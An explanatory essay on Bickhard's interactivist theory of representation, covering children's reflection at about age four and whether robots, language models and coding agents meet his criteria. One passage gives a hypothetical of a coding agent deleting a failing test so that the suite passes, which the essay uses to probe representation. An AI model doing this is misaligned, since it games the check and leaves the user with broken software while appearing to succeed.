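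Campbell pictures one simple computer on top of another. The lower machine can represent its environment but not itself, and the upper machine can represent the lower one. Only adding the upper machine requires new physical machinery, since it can then reach further levels by changing how it works. Each level can represent more abstract things than the one below. For example, a first-level system might repeat an action, while a higher level could represent the number of repetitions. Campbell applies the same idea to motivation and treats values as goals about goals.

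No system can skip a knowing level, because a third level without a second would have nothing to interact with. This claim follows from how Bickhard defines the levels, so observing children can't refute it directly. The claim becomes testable only if someone says in advance which tasks require which level.

Bickhard's more interesting prediction is that if the second level needs new machinery in the brain, it should depend on maturation and appear at roughly the same age in most children and in most areas of thought. Later levels need no new machinery, so the age at which they appear should vary between children and between areas of thought. Bickhard dates these predictions to 1973, before most of the evidence, and puts the shift to the second level at about age four. But Allen and Bickhard acknowledge that the theory predicts only the shift, not its age. Bickhard originally took the age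 from Piaget's findings about children's ability to imagine things they haven't seen.

### The leaning blocks

Many abilities improve at around four. The best-known example is understanding *false belief*. In one task Allen and Bickhard used, Johnny puts a cake somewhere and goes outside, and the cake is moved to the fridge while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that he will look for it in the fridge. Bickhard argues that beliefs, unlike toys, aren't things a child can act on, so thinking about them takes reflection. If he is right, younger children should also struggle with some purely physical problems.

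He devised such a problem in the 1970s. An experimenter holds a block on its edge and asks the child whether it will fall or stay up when she lets go. It falls, and so does a second block. She then leans the two against each other and asks again. A three-year-old can handle blocks in ways that presuppose much about how they behave. But according to Allen and Bickhard, the child can't yet think about the relation between the two blocks, and so should predict that they will fall. The problem has to be unfamiliar, because with enough practice a child could learn the right answer without any reflection.

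Allen and Bickhard recruited 74 American children aged three to five, three of whom gave no data. Each child had three trials with different materials and passed by getting at least two right. Twelve of 27 three-year-olds passed, compared with 17 of 20 four-year-olds and 20 of 23 five-year-olds. The improvement is large, but the three-year-olds' pass rate is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. The better evidence for Bickhard is that ten of the three-year-olds got no trials right, whereas only three or four would be expected to do so by guessing. Some of those ten may have failed trials because of mistakes about the single blocks, which also counted as errors.

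Of the 18 children who failed this task, 15 also failed the false-belief tasks. Of the 49 who passed it, 27 passed the false-belief tasks and 22 failed. We would expect this pattern if both tasks need reflection and false belief needs something else as well, but also if younger children are simply worse at both. The correlation between the two was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but it fell to 0.16 after Allen and Bickhard controlled for age. A harder version with three blocks correlated more strongly with the false-belief tasks, at 0.64 before controlling for age and 0.33 after.

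Allen and Bickhard had predicted that the correlations would survive this control. They explained the weaker result by saying that controlling for age removes the development they wanted to measure. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with either result, so these correlations do little to support it.

Allen, Çelik and Bickhard (2021), in *Age 4 transitions*, repeated the task with 72 Turkish children. They counted all nine answers, including those about single blocks, and the average score was 6.2 at age three, 8.1 at four and 8.5 at five. In a statistical model, improvement slowed at about 47 months, give or take roughly five months. The slowdown fits a sudden change, but it also fits steady improvement, because most four-year-olds find the test easy and scores can't rise above nine.

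The 2021 study also tested rival explanations. Children who have just seen two blocks fall may struggle to avoid saying "fall" a third time, to keep the facts in mind, or to switch between rules. Allen and colleagues measured each of these abilities and found that none correlated significantly with the blocks task once they controlled for age. The blocks task did correlate with a new test, Candy Monster, in which children predict the order in which a toy monster will eat three sweets after someone turns round the tube holding them. About 40 per cent of three-year-olds and about 90 per cent of older children passed Candy Monster.

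This contrast is weaker than it sounds. With age controlled, the blocks task correlated at 0.25 with Candy Monster and at 0.17 with rule switching. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but with about 70 children the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In two further tests, children had to predict the shape of an elastic band after someone removed pegs. Performance on these tests didn't jump at age four and wasn't related to the blocks task after controlling for age. Allen and colleagues concluded that the two tests were poor measures of reflection. They identified a plausible flaw in one, that the experimenter's gestures may have given away the answer, but only after seeing the results.

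Other psychologists also think that something general changes at about four. Josef Perner argues that children come to understand representations *as* representations. That explains false belief well, but the blocks task involves no misrepresentation. Philip Zelazo argues that children learn to combine conflicting rules under a higher rule. This fits the blocks task better, since the child might have to reconcile "blocks like this fall" with "these hold each other up". Graeme Halford explains the change by how many things a child can relate at once, but children should be able to relate two things by age two, so the blocks result is hard for him to explain.

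Allen, Mirski and Bickhard (2024), in *Beyond the mirror*, raise a more basic objection to Perner and Zelazo. They argue that both assume representations are encodings, and that reprocessing encodings can't produce new content. In Zelazo's theory, for example, labels help infants hold on to parts of their experience, but the labels get their content from descriptions already in long-term memory. Someone who rejects Bickhard's case against encodings won't be persuaded, and the experiments don't help settle the dispute.

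The evidence supports a marked improvement at about age four on a physical problem that looks easy, but it is much less clear that reflection causes it. Both experiments compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time. Allen and colleagues suggest studying children between three and a half and four more closely, which could show whether individuals improve suddenly and on several tasks together.

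### Reflection without feeling

Even if the second system exists, it would explain how we know our own thoughts, but not why experience feels like anything. Bickhard says in the 1998 paper that he leaves many issues about consciousness aside. Lundh finds the same gap in *The Whole Person*, where Bickhard describes experience as a flow of anticipation and says little about *sentience*, the capacity for sensations and feelings such as pain or hunger.

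In that book, Bickhard says that the qualities of experience are only implicit until we reflect on them, and that reflection in a sense constructs them. Lundh takes this to imply that only animals capable of reflection have feelings, and contrasts it with the common view that any animal that can learn is sentient. The age-four theory makes the implication harder to accept, because it would mean that a three-year-old who has burned her hand feels no pain. Bickhard could answer that the child has the experience and lacks only explicit knowledge of its qualities. But then her pain doesn't depend on reflection, and we can't use level 10 to judge whether a system can suffer.

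## Applying the levels to robots, language models and AI agents

Bickhard writes in the 1998 paper, "Neither computers nor connectionist networks, then, can be interactively representational", but he says robots could be. Connectionist networks are what we now usually call neural networks. He thinks that representation arises only from acting, and that computers and these networks merely receive and process inputs. He doesn't object to silicon or programs as such, and says in *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents* that representation arises in complex interactive systems "natural or artificial". He adds that a neural network can be an important part of such a system, although its activity doesn't represent anything by itself.

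The verdict therefore depends on what a machine is connected to and how it works, so the same chip could fall on either side. We can turn Bickhard's conditions into five questions, though he doesn't set them out as a test:

1. Does the system act, and do the results of its actions come back to it?
2. Is there more than one thing it could do next?
3. Does it select among them by the outcomes it anticipates?
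4. If an anticipated outcome doesn't occur, is that difference available inside the system?
5. Whose goal is it pursuing?

Selection by outcomes is the strictest of the conditions on how the system works. Bickhard accepts that triggering alone is good enough where the environment is reliable or mistakes do little harm, but not for animals and robots that repeatedly face new combinations of circumstances.

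### Robots and programs inspired by interactivism

*Interactivism in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligent Robotics* (Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov, 2006) surveys systems that put parts of the theory into practice. One is a robot controller design by Cherian and Troxell, who appealed explicitly to Bickhard. In their "behaviour networks", each module carries out a task, and the modules excite or inhibit one another. Cherian and Troxell treat the activity levels of these connections as indications of what the robot could do next.

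Stojanov and colleagues object that Cherian and Troxell set up the connections by hand, whereas Bickhard's theory requires the agent to learn them. The objection seems too strict for the 1998 list, where indications appear at level 4 and learning only at level 8. A frog, for example, might inherit the link between seeing a small moving thing and flicking its tongue. It matters more whether anything inside the robot differs when an indicated action fails, and levels of excitation don't guarantee that it does.

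Petitagé, a simulated agent that Stojanov and his colleagues built, can move forwards, backwards, left or right. For one experiment they left out its navigation system and gave it a single "inborn" sequence of nearly forty moves. It tried to carry out this sequence in two mazes, one made up mostly of corridors and the other more open. Whenever a wall blocked the next move, Petitagé skipped to the next possible one, so the moves it made depended on the maze. These shortened sequences averaged 19.6 moves in the corridor maze and 26.9 in the open one, with standard deviations of 2.18 and 3.46.

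This is level 3 sorting, but Petitagé did nothing with the result. To find out whether the sequences fell into two groups, Stojanov and colleagues calculated how unlike each pair was, using

d = 1 − c/n,

where c counts how often ordered selections of moves from the shorter sequence appear in the longer one, and n is a scaling number. Most values came out near the top of the range, so they substituted a smaller n and set any negative results to zero. They then plotted the sequences with a statistical method that places similar items close together, and drew the boundaries between the groups freehand. The plot's "stress", which measures how badly it fits the calculated distances, was 0.38, and statisticians usually consider even 0.2 poor.

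In the experiment by Stojanov and colleagues, only the researchers could tell the mazes apart. They acknowledge that Petitagé would still need a pattern detector to do so. A very simple rule might be enough. Given those averages and spreads, treating any run of more than 23 moves as the open maze would probably sort most runs correctly. If Petitagé applied that rule and then searched for food differently in each maze, it would be using its own states as level 4 requires.

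Buisson's program Tam-Tam comes closer. A user taps a rhythm on a single key, and the program predicts when the next tap will come. It starts with one scheme, for a steady beat. When its predictions fail, it stretches or compresses the intervals, and if that doesn't help, it creates new schemes by inserting, deleting or substituting notes. The schemes run in parallel, and the one that has predicted best supplies the next prediction. So Tam-Tam has alternative schemes to choose from, detects its errors and learns from them, in about 400 lines of code. But as Stojanov and colleagues describe it, its predictions have no effect on what the user taps.

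Tam-Tam is therefore awkward for Bickhard, who holds that no processing of inputs can produce representation. It predicts its next input, and a prediction can be wrong in a way that mere sorting can't. Bickhard could answer that waiting half a second and then checking for a tap is already a minimal interaction, but then his view excludes fewer machines than it seems to. If he doesn't count it as interaction, he has to explain why a system that can detect its own errors must also act in order to represent.

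Acting on the environment may make learning easier. The survey describes a comparison by Parisi and Cecconi of neural networks that passively receive their training data and networks that partly control their own input through actions. The active networks were better at learning hidden properties of their environment. This supports Bickhard's emphasis on action, but it concerns how well networks learn and doesn't show that a passive predictor represents nothing.

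In 2006 Stojanov and colleagues concluded that nobody had fully implemented Bickhard's model or seemed likely to soon. The main obstacle they identified was that researchers still decided by hand how many levels of abstraction a system had and when it should add one. This makes it hard to build the more complex kinds of representation, but a system could reach level 4 even if researchers still made these decisions.

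### A language model writing text

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The conclusions below about language models are inferred from Bickhard's criteria, not stated by him. In a more recent podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard*, he explained why the "encoding" view of representation hinders AI, according to the show notes. The notes don't mention language models.

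A single run of a language model is passive processing, because the model turns text into probabilities and receives no feedback from its output. Repeated runs are harder to classify, because each new token becomes part of the next input, so the model's output affects what it receives, as in an interactive system. But the text contains only what the user, the model and the sampling program have put there. The result of a robot's action also depends on its surroundings, so it may differ from the result the robot indicated. Any token can be added to the text, so adding one can't fail in this way.

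A model can still find mistakes in its own text. It might write that 17 × 24 is 398, get 408 when it checks by another method, and correct itself. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, say that language models don't notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them, but current models often make such checks unprompted. The model has access to the mismatch, which changes what it writes next. If this is representation, though, it is about the model's own calculation, not the outside world.

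In conversation, a language model receives replies that depend on the world outside the text. Suppose it suggests restarting a router, and the user replies that the connection is still down. The model may have anticipated that the connection would return, or it may just continue the conversation as people usually do when someone reports a fault. It would probably apologise in either case, so we can't tell from an apology which is true.

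During training, a procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network to reduce the error. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that this measure of error is external to the model. They are right about the finished model, whose network normally stays the same while people use it. But during training, the network and the procedure together resemble Tam-Tam, since they predict the next item in a series and correct for mistakes. If Tam-Tam has representations, that larger system may have them too.

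We therefore have to say exactly which system we are judging. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish a trained system, such as a particular frozen model, from an embedded system, which can also use tools or other resources while it runs.

### An agent that runs code and reads the error

An AI agent that writes software is an embedded system in this sense. A program carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results to the model as text. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a company's sales by month. The agent runs a script, and the computer returns an error because there is no file called "sales". It then lists the contents of the folder, finds a file called "sales_2026", changes the script and runs it again.

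The agent acts, and the result depends on which files exist. It could also have asked the user where the file was, or given up. The failure feeds back into the system and affects what it does next. By the 1998 criteria, there is a good case that the whole agent reaches level 4, even if the model alone does not. Bickhard's remark that neural networks can be parts of interactive systems supports judging the model and the agent separately, though he doesn't apply it to this case.

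*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) cites Griffiths and colleagues' view that current language models aren't cognitive agents because they lack perception of the world, integrated action loops, goal management, and the ability to revise their own models. That list fits a language model on its own better than it fits a coding agent, which has an action loop and can revise its plan after a failure, although its network usually stays the same.

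It is less clear that the agent selects actions by their anticipated outcomes. Programmers write error messages to tell people that something has gone wrong, and the model's training text contains many examples of how people respond. The agent might have learned only to link each message to a repair, as a heating controller switches to its other heater when it receives a fault signal.

We could test this with a result that isn't labeled as a failure. Suppose a command prints "0 rows". The agent should expect this if it has just deleted all the duplicate records and is checking whether any remain, but not if it has just loaded a year of sales. An agent that investigates only in the second case is taking account of what it was trying to do. Even so, it might have learned a more complicated link, between its response and the combination of task and message. To rule that out, researchers would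 have to find the activity inside the model that carries the expected result and change it. If the agent then treated "0 rows" as a failure where it had previously accepted it, that would be good evidence that its response depended on the anticipation.

An agent that passes this test may still represent less than its words suggest. Suppose it is asked to repair a program until all the tests pass, and it deletes the only test that fails. The agent gets the result it anticipated, but the user still has a broken program. If nothing inside the agent registers a failure, the content of its indication was "I can get the tests to pass here" rather than "I can make this program work". Similarly, the frog's representation is about eating and need not be about flies. An agent that noticed the program still gave wrong answers and restored the test would more plausibly represent whether the program works.

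An agent's description of itself isn't enough to settle this. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) discusses an older kind of program that chooses a plan from a library and "activates" it, after which people say that the program has an intention. Müller points out that we know only that something we call a plan has a property we call being activated. The same caution applies when a coding agent writes "My plan is to search the folder". The sentence helps the user follow what the agent is doing, but what the agent does when the search finds nothing would be better evidence of a plan.

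### Software environments and assigned goals

Bickhard's account of indication could apply to an agent that deals only with files, because it doesn't mention a body, and a folder of files can make an action succeed or fail just as a room can. In the 1998 paper, he does say that representation is natural in "situated autonomous embodied agents", and his examples of agents are animals and robots, so we could read him as excluding an agent that deals only with files.

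A similar dispute arose in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued that AI should start with complete robots acting in the real world. In 1993 Oren Etzioni replied that software agents would do just as well because, in Müller's summary, they too are situated in a kind of environment. Müller calls Bickhard's criticism of encodings "a serious challenge" but considers embodiment slightly beside the point.

On Bickhard's account, an agent working in a software environment can get its content by discovering what it can do with the files there, such as open one or run another. This answers the possible objection that the environment consists of human signs, so the agent only relates our encodings to one another. That would be a serious problem if the agent had to get its content from what the files mean to us.

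Whether a system has a goal is harder to settle. In 1998 Bickhard required only a switch for this, and elsewhere he says that selecting actions need not involve explicit goals. An instruction to keep working until the tests pass can easily meet the 1998 requirement. The user chose the condition, but whether the agent has met it still makes a difference inside the system.

On the opposite view, the standard of success belongs to whoever set it. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because the models don't generate their own norms or goals. Bickhard's work on self-maintenance supports them, because a crashed script doesn't threaten a coding agent's existence. An engineer could make the agent's survival depend on its success, for instance by shutting it down when it ran out of credit. But anyone with a copy could restart it unchanged, and the engineer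 would still have chosen the penalty.

For Bickhard, a goal has to count because of what it does now, so a history of training isn't enough to make a goal the agent's own. Training strengthens whatever led to success, somewhat as natural selection does, which might suggest that a trained agent has goals in the same way that a frog does. But Bickhard rejects Millikan's appeal to evolutionary history, and training is history too. A trained tendency to keep working until some condition holds counts as a goal by the 1998 standard. It doesn't help to keep the agent in existence, however, so present agents can meet that standard and still fail the self-maintenance condition that Bickhard develops elsewhere.

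### From self-maintenance to consciousness

Bishop and Nasuto use the self-maintenance condition to argue that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. They claim that a physical system computes only under a description, which requires someone to decide which of its physical states count as the same, where the system ends, and what its states stand for. Such a description can't make anything matter to the system itself. Hunger matters to an animal because it has to keep itself alive, and Bickhard explains how this need can make the animal's anticipations right or wrong for the animal itself. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that consciousness depends on metabolism, or on something that serves the same function.

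Bishop and Nasuto don't think a body is enough. What they call a "tin-can" robot has sensors and motors, but engineers made and assembled its parts, and the robot has no stake in what happens to it. They also describe a robot that Nasuto and others controlled with living rat neurons grown on electrodes. The neurons received signals from the sensors and sent commands back, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. They infer that living tissue needs the organisation of a whole living body to have either. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because neurons in a dish also lack most of the structure of a brain.

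In 1998, Bickhard was much more open to robots than Bishop and Nasuto are, since he allowed engineered switches to serve as goals. Part of the difference is that he was explaining representation, while they are explaining consciousness. To get from his account to their conclusion, we have to add that nothing can be conscious unless things can go well or badly for it. That may be true, but his account doesn't establish it.

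Bishop and Nasuto also rely on a stronger condition than Bickhard's. They take from the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen the idea that an organism as a whole produces and maintains each of its own parts. They cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this property completely or lacks it, so engineers can't approach it by adding parts. Bickhard's self-maintenance comes in simpler and more complex forms, and a candle flame has it even though it doesn't make its own wax. A robot that found its own power and repaired some of its own parts might satisfy Bickhard's condition but fail Rosen's.

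Bishop and Nasuto allow that a non-biological system could be conscious if it had the right self-maintaining dynamics. Chrisley objects that even if computation isn't sufficient for consciousness, it might be an essential part of something that is, just as a McLaren can't win a Grand Prix by itself but can be part of what wins one. Bishop and Nasuto reply that physical processes alone would produce the consciousness, whether or not we describe them as computation. On this view, a robot with a computer inside it could be conscious, as long as running the program isn't what makes it conscious.

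Marcin Miłkowski's work suggests that computation is also compatible with the kind of representation that Bickhard describes. In *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* (2015), he asks when representations really explain behaviour and when researchers are only using the word. His main example is the rat, which can find its way in complete darkness or through a water maze, apparently by using a map in its brain. He argues that this map has conditions of success because the rat has mechanisms for anticipating where different routes lead. If the rat anticipates food on the left and finds none, something in its map was wrong.

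This is close to Bickhard's account of indication, and the mechanism could well be computational. In *Explaining the Computational Mind* (2013), Miłkowski treats computation as something that organised physical parts do, and holds that a computational explanation is incomplete without an account of those parts. A robot could likewise calculate where two routes lead, take one, and detect that it had not ended in the state it anticipated. Such a robot might have representations, although its program alone would not.

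Bishop and Nasuto object that this still requires an observer. They argue that different machines can carry out the same computation, so a computation is an abstract type, and someone has to decide which machines belong to it. But the same reasoning would seem to make metabolism depend on an observer, since it is also a type that physically different organisms share, and nobody concludes that about digestion. Bishop and Nasuto can answer that each instance of metabolism is a physical process, whatever we call it, but Miłkowski can say the same about a robot that compares its anticipated state with its actual state.
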